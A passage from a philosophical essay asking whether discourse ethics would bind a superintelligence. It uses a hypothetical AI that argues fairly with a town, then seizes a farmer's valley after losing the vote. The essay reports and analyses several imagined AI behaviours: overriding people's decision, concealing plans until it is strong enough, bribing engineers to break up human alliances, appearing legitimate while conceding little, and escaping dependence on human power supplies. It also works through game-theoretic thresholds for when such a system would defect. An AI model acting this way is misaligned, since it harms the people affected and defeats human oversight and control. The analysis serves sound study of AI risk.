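But the farmer objects to losing her land, not to an error. The people who could criticize a claim aren't the same group as the people a decision affects. A retired hydrologist in another country could criticize the flood forecast even though the bulldozers won't affect her, while the farmer's baby grandson, who will lose his home, can't criticize anything yet. An argument that shows why the hydrologist's objection counts therefore doesn't show why the baby's interests count.

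Apel connects the two groups through the kind of question under discussion. If the machines claim that their division of the valleys is *justified*, anyone who stands to lose by it can ask them how. However, his essay in Benhabib and Dallmayr makes this conditional. People have to recognize discourse ethics if they want to settle disputed normative claims by giving reasons rather than by bargaining or open conflict. He adds that anyone who asks whether ethics is binding has already accepted that the answer should come from argument. Members of a mafia needn't ask that. The machines could argue sincerely about which valley gets the most rain and still bargain over who gets that valley.

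Arguing seems to presuppose only part of Apel's standard. Arguers presuppose that a good objection counts whoever makes it. The part that protects third parties applies only when arguers also want to justify what they do to other people, and a group of machines could argue very well without wanting that.

### Humans and ants

If the gap in ability were wide enough, the machines might not be able to argue with humans even if they wanted to. *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, by the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer, explores such a gap by imagining humans who serve ants. The paper is about how people could sensibly instruct a superintelligence, not about discourse ethics, but parts of its comparison apply to argument too.

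He writes a series of imaginary memoirs by these humans. In one, the humans aren't allowed to intervene in the world except by telling the ants things. They eventually manage to communicate where food and predators are, but they can't explain infectious disease at all, and the ants are helpless when a fungus arrives. In another, the humans get their satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they breed anteaters on huge farms and release them next to the colonies. Some of the anteaters eat a lot of ants before the humans kill them. The ants can't object, because they have no way to understand what an anteater farm is.

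If a superintelligence were as far beyond us as we are beyond ants, its plans for the valley might involve something the farmer had no concepts for, and then it couldn't ask her whether she agreed. Conitzer describes humans who have given up asking ants and set up a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences, which tries to work out what ants would want if they understood what humans understand. It has decided that ants would probably like to travel at close to the speed of light, so they could watch other colonies develop faster. A well-meaning superintelligence might set up a similar council for the town. Habermas would object that this is no substitute for a real discussion, but a real discussion with ants isn't possible.

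The comparison probably exaggerates the gap, and Conitzer allows that people might criticize it for several reasons. The most important difference for argument is that ants can't ask what a word means. The farmer can say that she doesn't follow, ask for a simpler explanation, and learn a new concept. Seventeenth-century doctors didn't know that bacteria cause disease, but schoolchildren now learn it without much trouble. Humans still might not be able to understand everything, because some explanations might have more steps than a person could follow in a lifetime.

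But the farmer wouldn't always need to understand the whole plan to object to it. A patient who can't follow a drug's biochemistry can still refuse it because it makes her sick. If the system could make the farmer understand that its project would cover her farm, she could object to that without knowing what the project was for. She would still have the language and logic that Kettner requires of arguers.

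A superintelligence could therefore be far more able than humans and still argue with them to some extent, but not if the gap were like the one between humans and ants. If the gap were that wide, discourse ethics would not protect the farmer, because it derives what people owe each other from their ability to exchange reasons. Its followers would need another account of why she mattered, as they already do for whales and babies.

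## Could it be fair in argument and ruthless in action?

At the first public meeting, the system tells the town that it would like people's agreement but isn't promising to abide by the vote. It then does everything the symmetry norms require. It hears everyone who wants to speak, answers honestly, pays for the independent river survey that the schoolteacher asks for, and threatens nobody. The town votes no, and the next morning the system clears the valley.

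This system really did argue with people and wanted to find out which claims hold, so premises 1 and 2 are true of it. It denies premise 7, that being committed to the symmetry norms also commits one to respecting people in action. It can say that the norms cover only how to hold a discussion, and that it followed them until the discussion ended.

The announcement at the first meeting matters because, if the system had let people think the vote would decide the outcome, it would have been insincere during the discussion, and so not fair in argument. Governments sometimes hold hearings about motorways they have already decided to build, and say openly that they have decided. People tend to find these hearings insulting, but officials can hold them without lying to anybody.

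If the bulldozers will come whatever anyone says, the farmer faces no penalty for objecting, so the announcement doesn't seem to be a threat, though a follower of Habermas might call it one. Still, the farmer may find it hard to speak freely to something that can take her house, and parties of such unequal power may be unable to argue with complete fairness. But suppose the system does argue with complete fairness.

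### Habermas's admission

Habermas saw the problem, although he was writing about humans. In "Discourse Ethics", the central essay of *Moral Consciousness and Communicative Action*, he concedes that a rule can be unavoidable within a discussion without being valid for what people do outside it. People may have to treat each other as equals and assume each other's honesty while they argue, but they can drop these assumptions when they stop. Anyone who wants the assumptions to govern action too must justify that separately.

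Habermas's separate justification relies on the principle of universalization, (U). The rules of discussion cover how people talk about a norm, but the norm itself covers what they do. If a norm that lets the most productive user take land fails (U) because the farmer couldn't accept losing her home, taking her land under that norm is still unjustified after the meeting ends. So Habermas doesn't need the rules of discussion to apply outside the town hall, as long as the verdict does.

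This is a better bridge than Apel's direct one, but it rests on (U), which in turn depends on Habermas's extra premise about what it means to justify a norm. Schelkshorn, in *Dialogische Vernunft und die Grundlagen interkultureller Ethik*, points out that Habermas takes a justified norm to be one that is "equally good" for everyone affected, which is already a view about justice. The philosopher Albrecht Wellmer objected that Habermas brought this premise in indirectly and illegitimately, and Ernst Tugendhat objected that it merely restated (U). If they are right, the system could keep arguing with humans without accepting the part of Habermas's theory that would protect the farm.

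Even if the system accepted (U), it would only know how to tell which norms are valid. Habermas came to treat (U) as a rule for arguing about norms, not as a principle of action, and Apel thought this threatened to empty discourse ethics of its moral content. The discourse principle (D) has the same problem. According to Kettner's *Discourse Ethics beyond Apel and Habermas*, (D) is a moral principle only if we read it as prescribing how rational people should recognize moral norms. The system could recognize that clearing the valley breaks a valid norm and still clear it. Habermas (1998) accepts that once morality loses its religious backing, someone can know what is right without being moved to do it. A believer who expected salvation to depend on how he lived had a reason to act on his moral knowledge, and discourse ethics gives a machine no similar reason.

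### Respect for arguments and respect for people

Wellmer's main objection, in *Ethik und Dialog* (1986), is that a duty not to suppress arguments isn't a duty to treat people well. In a passage that Schelkshorn quotes, he grants Apel and Habermas that the norms of argument aren't like the rules of a game, which people can join or leave as they please. One of these norms forbids us to suppress arguments that bear on our own claims, and no being that speaks and argues can escape it. But he thinks these norms are about arguments, whoever makes them, while moral norms are about people, however good or bad their arguments are.

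If the farmer sends the system a good argument about the flood forecast on an anonymous postcard, the system has to weigh it as carefully as if she had made it in person. Once it has done so, it has met its obligation to the argument. The man whose parents are buried in the cemetery may argue badly, repeating himself, getting dates wrong and losing on every point. The system owes his arguments very little, but that doesn't make it any more acceptable to dig up his parents.

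Schelkshorn develops the objection by saying that morality requires us to recognize other people as beings who can be harmed in body and mind, not only as partners in discussion. His standard example of a moral act is helping someone in need, which aims at her welfare and not at agreement with her. If the farmer fell into the river, the system ought to pull her out, and it wouldn't need to discuss it with her first.

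He also considers Nazi officers who ask a householder whether Jews are hiding in his house. Nearly everyone thinks the householder should protect the people in hiding, but if the question were only part of a discussion about what is true, his role would be to answer it correctly. Apel could reply that the officers have guns and so aren't taking part in a discussion, which means the householder owes them no answer. That seems right, and it weakens the example. But it only explains why he may keep quiet or lie. It doesn't explain why he should risk his life for the people in hiding, and the obvious explanation is that their lives matter.

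A defender of discourse ethics has a partial answer to Wellmer. New arguments come from people, so harming people can suppress arguments. If the system killed the schoolteacher, locked him up or burned his parish records to avoid his next objection, it would break the norm against suppressing arguments, which Wellmer accepts. This gives people some important protection from the system's actions. But it doesn't protect the farm, because the farmer could dispute the flood forecast just as well from a rented room in the next town. The protection would also lapse if the system became certain that nobody had anything left to teach it.

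### The only court

Apel raises the objection himself in his essay in Benhabib and Dallmayr. An opponent might say that the norms of argument apply only when people put their practical interests aside to see which claims hold, and not in real conflicts of interest. Apel accepts part of this. He grants that discussion aimed only at well-founded agreement is an idealization, which he traces to Socrates's contrast between his own way of arguing and the rhetoric of the Sophists. Outside such discussions, people normally mix the search for agreement with the pursuit of advantage.

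Apel replies that discussion isn't just one of what Wittgenstein called "language games", the many practices in which people use words, such as giving orders, telling jokes and praying. People make claims in all these practices, and other people dispute them. The farmer claims to own a field, for example, and a surveyor claims that her fence is in the wrong place. A disputed claim can be justified only by reasons that bear on the dispute, and so only through discussion. The English version of the essay calls discussion the "only conceivable instance" of justification, but the German word *Instanz* can mean a court, which probably conveys Apel's thought better. Because disputed claims from every other practice end up in this court, he concludes that its norms are binding for practical conflicts too. He adds that nobody can seriously begin to argue without presupposing this.

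Apel is right that the system can't sensibly say, "Taking the valley is justified, but no reasons could ever show it." If it claims to be justified, it has to defend that claim by argument, even though the claim is about sending in bulldozers. In this sense, what happens outside the town hall is also subject to argument.

But a court's authority over farms is different from its rules of procedure. People must stand for the judge and speak in turn in court, but not in a farmer's field. The court's judgment does bind farmers there, but it depends on the law of property, which nobody could work out from the rules of procedure. In the same way, Apel's reply shows that a claim to be justified in taking the valley has to survive argument, but not that people's equality as speakers carries over to their land. For that he needs a further principle about whose needs count.

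Apel's court also can't compel anyone to take part. By his own account, it is only for people who want to settle a moral dispute by reasons, and the system in the valley may not want that. The farmer can demand its reasons, but that doesn't commit the system to anything.

### Three systems

We can see how far Apel's reply applies by comparing three systems that differ only in what they claim. Each argues seriously, follows the symmetry norms, and clears the valley after the vote. The *justifier* claims that clearing the valley is right, the *forecaster* claims only that its factual statements are true, and the *abstainer* claims nothing about the valley.

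| System | What it tells the farmer | Does clearing the valley make it contradict itself? |
|---|---|---|
| Justifier | "It is right for me to take your land." | Yes, if it dismisses her objections or admits that it can't answer them |
| Forecaster | "The river will flood, and tomorrow I will take your land." | No |
| Abstainer | Nothing about her land | No |

For Apel and Habermas, to claim that an action is right is to claim that everyone affected could accept it for good reasons. The farmer tells the justifier that she couldn't accept losing her land, because she would lose her home and the compensation wouldn't buy another farm. Suppose it replies, "I have no answer to that, but taking your land is still right." It is then claiming that she could accept the action for good reasons while admitting that it has none to give her. If it refuses to listen to her, it has the same problem, because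 it is claiming that its action could be defended against objections it won't hear.

Losing the vote doesn't by itself produce a contradiction. The justifier may sincerely think that the town has made a mistake and would change its mind after more discussion. The charge of contradiction also assumes a particular meaning of "right". If the justifier is a utilitarian and takes "right" to mean "produces the most happiness overall", it can hold that taking the land is right even though the farmer could never accept it. Apel would have to show that this account of rightness is wrong, and pointing out that the justifier is arguing wouldn't be enough.

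The justifier can also escape its obligation by giving up its claim to be right. It can tell the farmer, "You have convinced me that this isn't right. I am going to do it anyway." A borrower who takes back his promise still owes the debt, but the rules of discussion require people to withdraw a claim when they hear a good objection. The justifier can therefore concede the argument and take her farm without breaking those rules.

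After that, the justifier is in the same position as the forecaster, which never claimed that its actions were right. The forecaster has to answer the schoolteacher's questions about the river, and it does. When the farmer asks what gives it the right to take her land, it says it doesn't claim any right. It does make a claim to truth when it says it will take the land tomorrow, but that claim is true, and she can check it the next day.

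Apel would disagree that the forecaster owes people so little. Schelkshorn quotes a late text in which Apel says that everyone who takes part in a serious discussion about truth has already accepted the duties of discourse morality towards all possible partners. But the duties that most plausibly come with a claim to truth are to weigh objections impartially, to give everyone an equal chance to raise them, and to use no force against those who do. The forecaster has done all this for its claims about the river. Schelkshorn argues that these duties become part of a specifically moral responsibility only when people connect them with moral claims, and the forecaster makes none.

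Habermas also replies that every utterance involves a claim to rightness as well as to truth. If so, the forecaster can't avoid making a claim to rightness. But someone who gives a flood forecast at a public meeting claims at most that it is right to give the forecast there. The schoolteacher might dispute this if the forecast frightened the children. The forecaster could answer that people who live by a river ought to know about floods, and it still wouldn't have defended the bulldozers.

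The abstainer is even further from contradicting itself. Unlike a machine that never speaks to people, it argues with them, but about other things. It might spend the evening helping the schoolteacher date his parish records and never mention the valley. Schelkshorn remarks that for Socrates, a claim to truth brings a duty to tell others what one has found to be true. Perhaps, then, the abstainer ought to have told the farmer its plan, which would have given her a night to pack.

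People regularly do things they believe are wrong, and they don't always feel a need to pretend otherwise. This weakens an argument a defender could make, that the abstainer makes a claim simply by acting because anyone who does something deliberately implies that it is right. A machine's deliberate action may imply only that the machine expects it to work.

So only the justifier contradicts itself, and only if it keeps claiming to be right when it can no longer answer objections. Human rulers often do this because they need people to see their power as legitimate. Whether a superintelligence would also need legitimacy depends on what it needs from people.

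### Alexy's bridge

Robert Alexy, whose list of discussion rules Habermas borrowed, agrees that these are only rules for talking. In *Discourse Theory and Human Rights* (1996), he accepts that one person can treat another as an equal in discussion without recognizing her as free and equal in action. He tries to close the gap with a premise about what it takes to join a discussion *seriously*. In outline, the argument runs:

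1. Someone takes part seriously in a discussion about a conflict only if he wants to resolve the conflict through an agreement that discussion produces and keeps under review.
2. Whoever wants this accepts that the other participants have a right to act on the principles they judge to be correct after due reflection. Alexy calls this the principle of autonomy.
3. Whoever accepts the principle of autonomy can't consistently deny the others a general right to freedom in action, and Alexy derives more specific human rights from this one.

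The argument depends mostly on its second step. If people are to resolve a conflict by agreement, they have to be free to act on what they conclude. Someone who wanted to resolve a conflict this way, but also reserved the right to make everybody do as he liked, would want the agreement both to decide the matter and not to decide it. If the system had come to the town hall wanting the town's agreement to decide who gets the valley, it would contradict itself by clearing the valley after the town refused.

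But our system announced at the start that the vote wouldn't decide the matter. It wanted to know which claims were true and changed its mind when given a good reason, so it was serious in the ordinary sense, but not in Alexy's. His definition already includes a willingness to let the outcome of the discussion govern what happens next, which is most of what the farmer wanted an argument to establish. Negotiators who come to talks hoping for agreement but keep an army in reserve don't meet the definition either.

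Alexy acknowledges this limit. He thinks the rules of discussion bind only those who have an interest in correctness, that is, who want to resolve conflicts correctly and not just in their own favour. Whether someone has this interest is a question of fact. Most people quite plausibly have some of it, since even children care whether a decision is fair, at least when it goes against them.

A superintelligence would have an interest in correctness only if correctness were one of its final goals or a means to one. An interest in correct flood forecasts wouldn't be enough, because correctness in Alexy's sense includes a fair answer to who should have the land. According to the orthogonality thesis, a system could be extremely intelligent with or without this interest. We could therefore learn something from Alexy's argument about what a well-designed system would be committed to, but its designers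 would first have to give it this interest.

### The problem of time

Even a commitment that covers action might last only as long as the discussion. Hoppe's libertarian version of the argument, for example, concerns bodies as well as speech. If arguing with someone means recognizing her right to control her own body, the system can't consistently argue with the farmer while maintaining that it is allowed to drag her out of the room.

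Ashbach (2021), in *Limited Self-Ownership*, objects that someone who argues has conceded at most that people own themselves temporarily. The system could hold, without contradicting itself, that the farmer has a right to as much control of her body as she needs to listen now, but will have no such right once the meeting is over. Ashbach quotes another critic, Ethan Waters, who jokingly asked whether all living people must be constantly eating, since people have to eat to live.

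Ashbach doubts that arguers concede even the temporary right. He imagines a security guard who is using a private telephone line when an intruder picks up another receiver. The guard tells the intruder over the line to hang up. He relies on the intruder using the telephone to hear him, but he isn't conceding that the intruder has a right to use it. Similarly, the system may need the farmer to use her ears while not accepting that she has any right to them.

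Kinsella (2002), in *Defending Argumentation Ethics*, sides with Hoppe and quotes his comparison with a mathematical proof, which stays valid after the mathematician has finished. Ashbach's answer to comparisons of this kind is that a conclusion does stay true after the argument ends, but it still covers only what was proved. If Hoppe has proved only that people have a right to control their bodies while they argue, that will still be true next week, but it won't show that a farmer who has stopped arguing has the same right.

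Kinsella also argues, more convincingly, that people can justify or condemn an action only by arguing, usually before or after the action itself. If conclusions reached in argument applied only to arguing, nobody could show that a theft was wrong. Like Apel's similar reply about the only court, this shows that people at Monday's meeting can judge Tuesday's bulldozing, but not that the rights they need for the meeting still hold on Tuesday.

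Apel has an answer that Hoppe can't use. His community of arguers is unlimited, and anyone can object to a claim to truth at any time, so in a sense the discussion never ends. If the system still claims on Tuesday that its forecast is true, it still owes the farmer a hearing. This would extend her rights as an arguer indefinitely, but those rights wouldn't include a right to a particular valley.

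### Acting strategically for good reasons

A ruthless system might also use the exception that Apel makes for responsible people who can't rely on their opponents to follow the norms of discourse. In Benhabib and Dallmayr, he points out that the problem remains even when two politicians both accept discourse ethics in good faith, because neither can be certain that the other does. His example is disarmament talks, in which both sides might sincerely want to get rid of their weapons but neither can safely go first.

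Apel wasn't thinking of machines, but a superintelligence could describe its own position in much the same way. It would have something to protect, since people might switch it off and might lie to it about whether they intended to. It might then say that it is taking the valley as a precaution, to secure a power supply that nobody can cut off.

This excuse is weak in the town's case. Apel makes the exception for agents who can't trust others, not for agents who want something others have, and the townspeople did nothing to the system except vote. Apel also requires agents who use the exception to work towards freer and more equal discussion, and taking the valley goes against that duty. A system that asks people what they think and then flattens their houses makes the next honest discussion harder, because people won't believe that taking part is worth the trouble.

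The excuse also gets weaker as the system gets stronger. Apel writes about states that have to balance each other's power, whereas a system that could defeat every opponent would need few precautions. By his reasoning, a system has the most latitude while people can still shut it down. This is not very reassuring, since such a system could use the excuse to hide its plans until it was strong enough not to need one.

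A more sophisticated system might appeal to another of the essay's claims, that the state needs power partly to enforce, as far as it can, what everyone concerned would agree to, even when a limited group has agreed otherwise. If the system wanted to turn the valley into a reservoir for a city of two million people, who had no vote at the town meeting, it could say that the townspeople were a limited group and that it was acting for everyone concerned. Human governments have taken valleys for reservoirs on roughly these grounds, and sometimes they were probably right.

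But Apel says that a majority decision reached through public discussion comes closer to the ideal agreement among everyone than the judgement of an "enlightened ruler" or an elite does. A superintelligence that worked out the ideal agreement by itself would be a ruler of this kind. It might judge better than any human ruler has, and Apel, writing in the 1980s, gives no argument that a machine couldn't. On his view, though, it should put the case for the reservoir to the city and the valley together, and let them decide.

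The townspeople could use the exception too. They can't be any surer of the system's intentions than one politician can be of another's, and they have more to lose if they misjudge it. Apel's ethics would therefore allow them to argue with the system in good faith while keeping control of its electricity supply.

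## Does dependence on human cooperation change the answer?

If the town owns the substation that powers the system, the system can't safely clear the valley after losing the vote, because someone could switch off its computers the same afternoon. This gives it a reason to leave the farmer alone that doesn't depend on performative contradictions. That reason might repair the argument from Apel and Habermas, or it might protect the town without relying on their argument.

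An AI system could depend on people in three ways. *Material* dependence means that people supply what it needs to run, such as electricity, chips, labour and legal permission. *Epistemic* dependence means that human criticism corrects errors it wouldn't find alone. *Constitutive* dependence would mean that the system couldn't be a reasoner at all without humans, just as nobody could be a chess champion without other players.

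These kinds of dependence would support different premises of the argument. A materially dependent system has a reason to talk to people, which helps premise 1, that it argues with them. But needing their electricity doesn't give it a reason to argue seriously, so premise 2 gets no support. An epistemically dependent system has a reason to argue seriously, at least on questions where it wants people to find its mistakes. A constitutively dependent system, if there were one, could never permanently leave the discussion. Its dependence would also support premises 3 and 5, because a system that could reason only by answering to people would find it hard to deny that its claims were open to their judgement or that their objections counted.

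Dependence on human cooperation gives little support to premise 7, the claim that a commitment to fair argument is also a commitment to respect people in action. But the town may not need premise 7 if the system needs the townspeople's cooperation too much to risk offending them.

AI systems currently depend on people for nearly all their material needs. People mine the metals, run the power stations and repair the cooling pumps. A single Dutch company, ASML, supplies the machines that print the most advanced chips, and each machine has about 100,000 parts. An AI could take over software work more easily than this kind of work, so it might become very good at improving its own code while still needing electricians. Nobody knows how long that stage would last.

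### Creatures too weak to resist

In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes argues that self-interest gives people a reason to keep their agreements. He imagines a "Foole" who thinks it reasonable to break an agreement whenever breaking it pays. Hobbes answers that nobody can survive without allies, and that people who knew the Foole's views would accept him as an ally only by mistake, which he can't count on.

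This is a good reason for the Foole to keep his word, as long as he needs allies. Hobbes thought everyone needs them, because even the weakest person can kill the strongest by a secret plot or by joining with others. But he also considered someone who wasn't vulnerable in this way. He thought that God rules by irresistible power, and that a man with such power would have had no reason not to rule everyone else as he saw fit.

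In *An Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume imagines a species of rational creatures living among us who are so much weaker in body and mind that they can never resist us or make us feel their resentment. He thinks the "laws of humanity" would bind us to treat them gently, but justice wouldn't restrain us, and they would have to give up at once whatever we wanted. In his view, people have rules of justice and property because the rules are useful, and they would be useless between such unequal parties.

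Hume's creatures are rational, so presumably they can argue. Apel would say that this gives them equal standing with us. Hume thinks the rules of justice don't cover them unless they can also cause trouble. A defender of Apel can reply that Hume has only explained why people set up such rules, not what they owe to those the rules leave out. That may be right, but the farmer also wants to know what the system will do, and Hume's explanation helps more with that.

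A machine might treat weaker creatures worse than Hume expects humans to, because the gentleness he expects comes from sympathy, which a machine may not have. Even human sympathy hasn't been very reliable. Hume adds that Europeans' superiority over the peoples they called Indians made them "throw off all restraints of justice, and even of humanity".

Hume also mentions that men in many nations had reduced women to something like slavery. Men could do this because they were stronger when they acted together, but he thought that women could usually break up the alliance by winning men over. The system might break up an alliance in the town in much the same way. It needs the engineers at the substation but not the farmer. If it offered the engineers free electricity for life, they might decide that the valley was none of their business. Its dependence on the engineers protects the farmer only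 as long as they are willing to take her side.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith says that in the world Yudkowsky describes, only hard power and ethics can protect boundaries, such as those around people's property, and the AIs have all the power and none of the ethics. Carlsmith himself thinks tolerance and secure boundaries also have practical benefits, such as saving resources that would otherwise go into conflict. But he notes that these benefits often depend on the parties having broadly comparable power. A party that could win a fight using almost no resources doesn't save much by avoiding it.

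### Keeping an agreement while it pays

Apel thought that the "criminal reservation" of self-interested parties permanently weakens Hobbes's kind of agreement. In Benhabib and Dallmayr, he says that Hobbes's human "wolf" can gain both from living in an orderly state and from breaking its laws when he can get away with it. Apel concludes that we can't explain how such wolves would ever get from the state of nature to a working legal state.

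This conclusion may be too strong. People who distrust each other sometimes keep agreements for years because both sides expect to go on dealing with each other. A simple calculation shows when this works. Suppose that every year the town maintains the system's power lines and the system stays out of the valley. The town can cheat by taking payment and neglecting the lines, and the system can cheat by taking a few fields. The table gives each side's gain for one year, with the system's first.

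| | Town keeps the agreement | Town breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| System keeps the agreement | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| System breaks it | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. In any single year each side does better by cheating, whatever the other does, although both would rather have 3 than 1. If the game repeats, each side can threaten to stop cooperating for good once the other has cheated. Let *w* be the weight the system gives to next year's gain compared with this year's, so that *w* = 0.9 means that a gain next year counts for 90% as much. If both sides always keep the agreement, it is worth

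3 + 3*w* + 3*w*² + … = 3 ÷ (1 − *w*)

to the system. If the system cheats now, it gets 5 this year and 1 in every later year, which is worth

5 + *w* ÷ (1 − *w*).

Keeping the agreement is at least as good if

*w* ≥ (5 − 3) ÷ (5 − 1) = 0.5.

So a system that cares about next year at least half as much as this year can keep the agreement out of self-interest alone. It must also expect the town to keep the agreement, since two parties who expect each other to cheat will both cheat, however patient they are. The criminal reservation does no harm here because the system never has occasion to use it.

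Now suppose that the system builds a small generator, so that it gets 2.5 a year instead of 1 when cooperation breaks down. The threshold becomes

(5 − 3) ÷ (5 − 2.5) = 0.8.

If a bigger generator raises that figure to 3, the threshold is 1, and no weight below 1 is enough. The system then does as well alone as it does with the town, so it loses nothing later by taking the extra 2 now. The townspeople have kept the agreement throughout, and the system hasn't broken it by building the generator, because it never promised not to.

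The system may also cheat before the generator is ready. Suppose it gives next year a weight of 0.95 but thinks there is a 50% chance that it will no longer need the town by then. Once it no longer needs the town, it expects to be equally well off whether or not it has cheated. The weight it gives to next year's cooperation is therefore 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475, which is below the original threshold of 0.5. If both sides knew which year would be the last, neither would have a reason to cooperate in that year. Each could foresee this, so neither would have a reason to cooperate in the year before, and so on back to the start.

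Material dependence therefore gives the system a motive to treat the town well while it needs the town, but also a motive to stop needing it. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis suggests that the second motive would be common, because a system with almost any final goal can pursue that goal more securely if nobody else controls its power supply.

### Would a superintelligence go on trading?

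A superintelligence that could manage without people might still do better by cooperating with them. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that humans and powerful AIs with different goals would by default be in something like a prisoner's dilemma, where each side has a reason to disable the other first. They propose giving such AIs the legal rights to own property, make contracts and sue people who harm them. Both sides could then make many small trades, which would give each more to lose from conflict.

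The numbers from the valley show how this might help. If trade raises what each side gets from cooperation from 3 to 4, the threshold falls from 0.5 to

(5 − 4) ÷ (5 − 1) = 0.25.

Even a system that gets 3 a year from its generator alone would keep the agreement if it gave next year a weight of at least 0.5.

The economic principle of comparative advantage shows that people could still have something to trade with a system that did everything better than they did. Suppose that in an hour the system can design 1,000 machine parts or repair 100, and a farmer can design one or repair two. The system is better at both, but each repair takes it as long as ten designs. If it gives the farmer five designs for each repair, she gets ten for an hour's work instead of the one she could have made herself. The system gives up ten designs for two repairs that would have taken it the time for twenty.

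People often object that a superintelligence would no more trade with us than we trade with ants. The AI researcher Katja Grace replies in *We Don't Trade with Ants* (2023) that ants could do many useful things for us, such as cleaning cracks we can't reach, keeping other insects off crops, and leaving our houses before we poison them. Grace thinks we don't trade with them mainly because we can't talk to them, and a superintelligence could talk to us. This seems right about ants. But being able to talk removes only one obstacle to trade, and the system in the town hall could already talk to people.

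Yudkowsky and Soares think that the land, energy and matter people live on would be worth more to a superintelligence than anything people could sell it. Comparative advantage doesn't count against this, because it shows only that trading with the farmer is better than ignoring her, not that it is better than taking her farm. If she works 2,000 hours a year, she makes 4,000 repairs, and the system saves five designs on each, or 20,000 in all. But if she lives on food from her farm, and computers on the same land could produce 50,000 designs a year, the system gains more by taking the land, even though it loses her repairs.

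Yudkowsky points out in *The Sun Is Big, But Superintelligences Will Not Spare Earth a Little Sunlight* (2024) that the law of comparative advantage didn't save horses from slaughter when cars arrived. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from more than 20 million in the 1910s to about 3 million by 1960. Horses could still pull carts as well as before, but their work was often no longer worth the cost of their feed.

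In the same essay, Yudkowsky answers people who hope that a superintelligence would have so much that it would leave us alone. The Earth catches less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so sparing it would mean giving up very little. Yudkowsky replies that a man with 170 billion dollars won't give you 77 dollars just because it is a similarly tiny share of his wealth. This is a fair reply to people who rely only on how little the superintelligence would lose. It is weaker against Salib and Goldstein, who think the superintelligence would get something in return, although they need this to stay true as it improves.

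The science journalist Andréa Morris (2025) takes a more optimistic view in *Rational Superautotrophic Diplomacy (SupraAD)*. Morris argues that any advanced intelligence will resist control, so people will eventually have to negotiate with it and offer it incentives. Humans are heterotrophs, organisms that must consume other living things for energy, and Morris thinks this biases us towards seeing every relationship as a contest that somebody loses. A machine doesn't need to consume living things, and if it could develop without our bias, it would probably come to see stable coexistence as a good strategy.

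Plants make this doubtful. They don't eat each other either, but a tall tree still takes light from the plants beneath it. A machine that ran on sunlight would have no need to eat the farmer, but it could still want her fields for solar panels. Morris also points to organisms that gave up dominance for a stable life together, citing the biologist Lynn Margulis, who is best known for her work on mitochondria, the parts of our cells that descend from free-living bacteria. But mitochondria have lost most of their genes and can't leave, and our cells can't do without them. The partnership lasts because neither side can live without the other, whereas the system could leave the town as soon as it had a generator and some robots. Morris calls the framework speculative, and it would need to explain why a superintelligence would stay dependent on people.

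Even if it did, "negotiation" in Morris's sense can be chemical, mechanical or electrical, and needn't involve giving anyone reasons. A superintelligence could reach a stable arrangement with the town this way without accepting any of the norms that Apel and Habermas describe.

### Rulers who give reasons

Of the three systems that cleared the valley after a fair discussion, only the justifier, which claimed that taking the land was right, risked contradicting itself. Robert Alexy gives a reason to expect a system that depends on people to behave like the justifier.

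According to Bertea's *Fondazione della ragione pratica, diritto e teoria del discorso* (2015), Alexy observes that even rulers with absolute power usually justify what they do, or at least appear to, instead of relying on force alone. People are more likely to accept a demand if it comes with reasons. So anyone who wants to get as much as possible for himself over the long run has a reason to argue for his demands instead of just announcing them.

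In his essay "Of the First Principles of Government" (1741), Hume explained why rulers need willing supporters. He wrote that a sultan of Egypt might drive his harmless subjects like animals, but had to lead his own soldiers like men, by their opinion. The soldiers had to believe that he was entitled to command them, or that obeying him was in their interest. A ruler can't control all his guards by fear at once, because he needs some of them to carry out his threats.

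While the system depends on the substation's engineers, it is like a sultan who depends on his guards. It has to give the engineers some account of why it should have the valley, and they can test that account. Human tyrants always have to persuade somebody, but a superintelligence that could build enough robots to act as its guards would not, and it might be the first ruler in that position.

Even while the system needs the engineers' cooperation, Alexy's argument gives it a reason only to *seem* right to them, and he doesn't claim more than this. Bertea quotes him as saying that no transcendental argument (one that derives norms from what some unavoidable practice presupposes) can produce interests or motivations. A ruler who argues because it benefits him may not care about being right, as long as others think he is.

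Bertea objects that Alexy makes the authority of reason depend on its usefulness, so that it doesn't hold for people who care little about their long-term advantage. A superintelligence raises a different problem. It would probably care a great deal about its long-term advantage, and could therefore work out when arguing no longer served that advantage. According to Bertea, Alexy also accepts that people can choose when to assert something and when to keep quiet without contradicting themselves. So the system could argue at length about compensation for flooded crops and say nothing about its plans for next spring.

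A show of respect can still do some good. The political theorist Jon Elster uses the phrase "civilizing force of hypocrisy" to describe how people who pretend to argue for the common good end up moderating their demands. If the system has told the engineers that it needs the valley because of the floods, it will have trouble explaining why it also wants the hill. To appear to listen, it also has to give way now and then when everyone can see that it has lost the argument.

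How much a ruler must concede to appear legitimate depends on how easily people see through the pretence. Given how persuasive AI models already are, a superintelligence could probably appear legitimate while conceding less than any king has. Its dependence on human cooperation would then lead it to speak respectfully to everyone but give up very little.

### Depending on critics

Epistemic dependence looks more promising for discourse ethics, because a system that wants people to find its mistakes needs their honest objections. If the schoolteacher fears the system or wants to please it, his agreement is weak evidence that it is right. The system therefore has a reason not to threaten him, and perhaps a reason not to clear the valley either, since people who saw that happen might be careful about what they said afterwards.

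If a superintelligence needed human critics to argue with, it would have a motive to act with some respect toward them. But that motive would protect only critics, and only as many as the system needs. It might keep a few hundred people in comfort, encourage them to contradict it, and take everyone else's land. This would work only if the critics didn't know about it or didn't mind.

Some questions do seem to require more than one participant. Alexy (1988), in *Problems of Discourse Theory*, argues that a practical discussion, one about what people should do, needs several real participants. When interests conflict, the right answer depends on how each person understands her own interests, and arguments can change this understanding. The farmer might come to think that she cares about farming near her sister, not about these particular fields. Alexy says that whether and how she revises her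 view is finally up to her.

But Alexy allows that one person can come close to such a discussion by imagining it. They can draw on everyday life, literature and science to make well-founded guesses about what others would say, and these guesses are useful though uncertain. This concession helps a superintelligence more than it helps anyone Alexy had in mind. If the system had read every letter the farmer ever wrote, it might guess what she would say better than her husband could. It would still have only a prediction of her decision. That matters to Habermas, who insists on a real discussion, but it would matter to the system only if it wanted her to decide.

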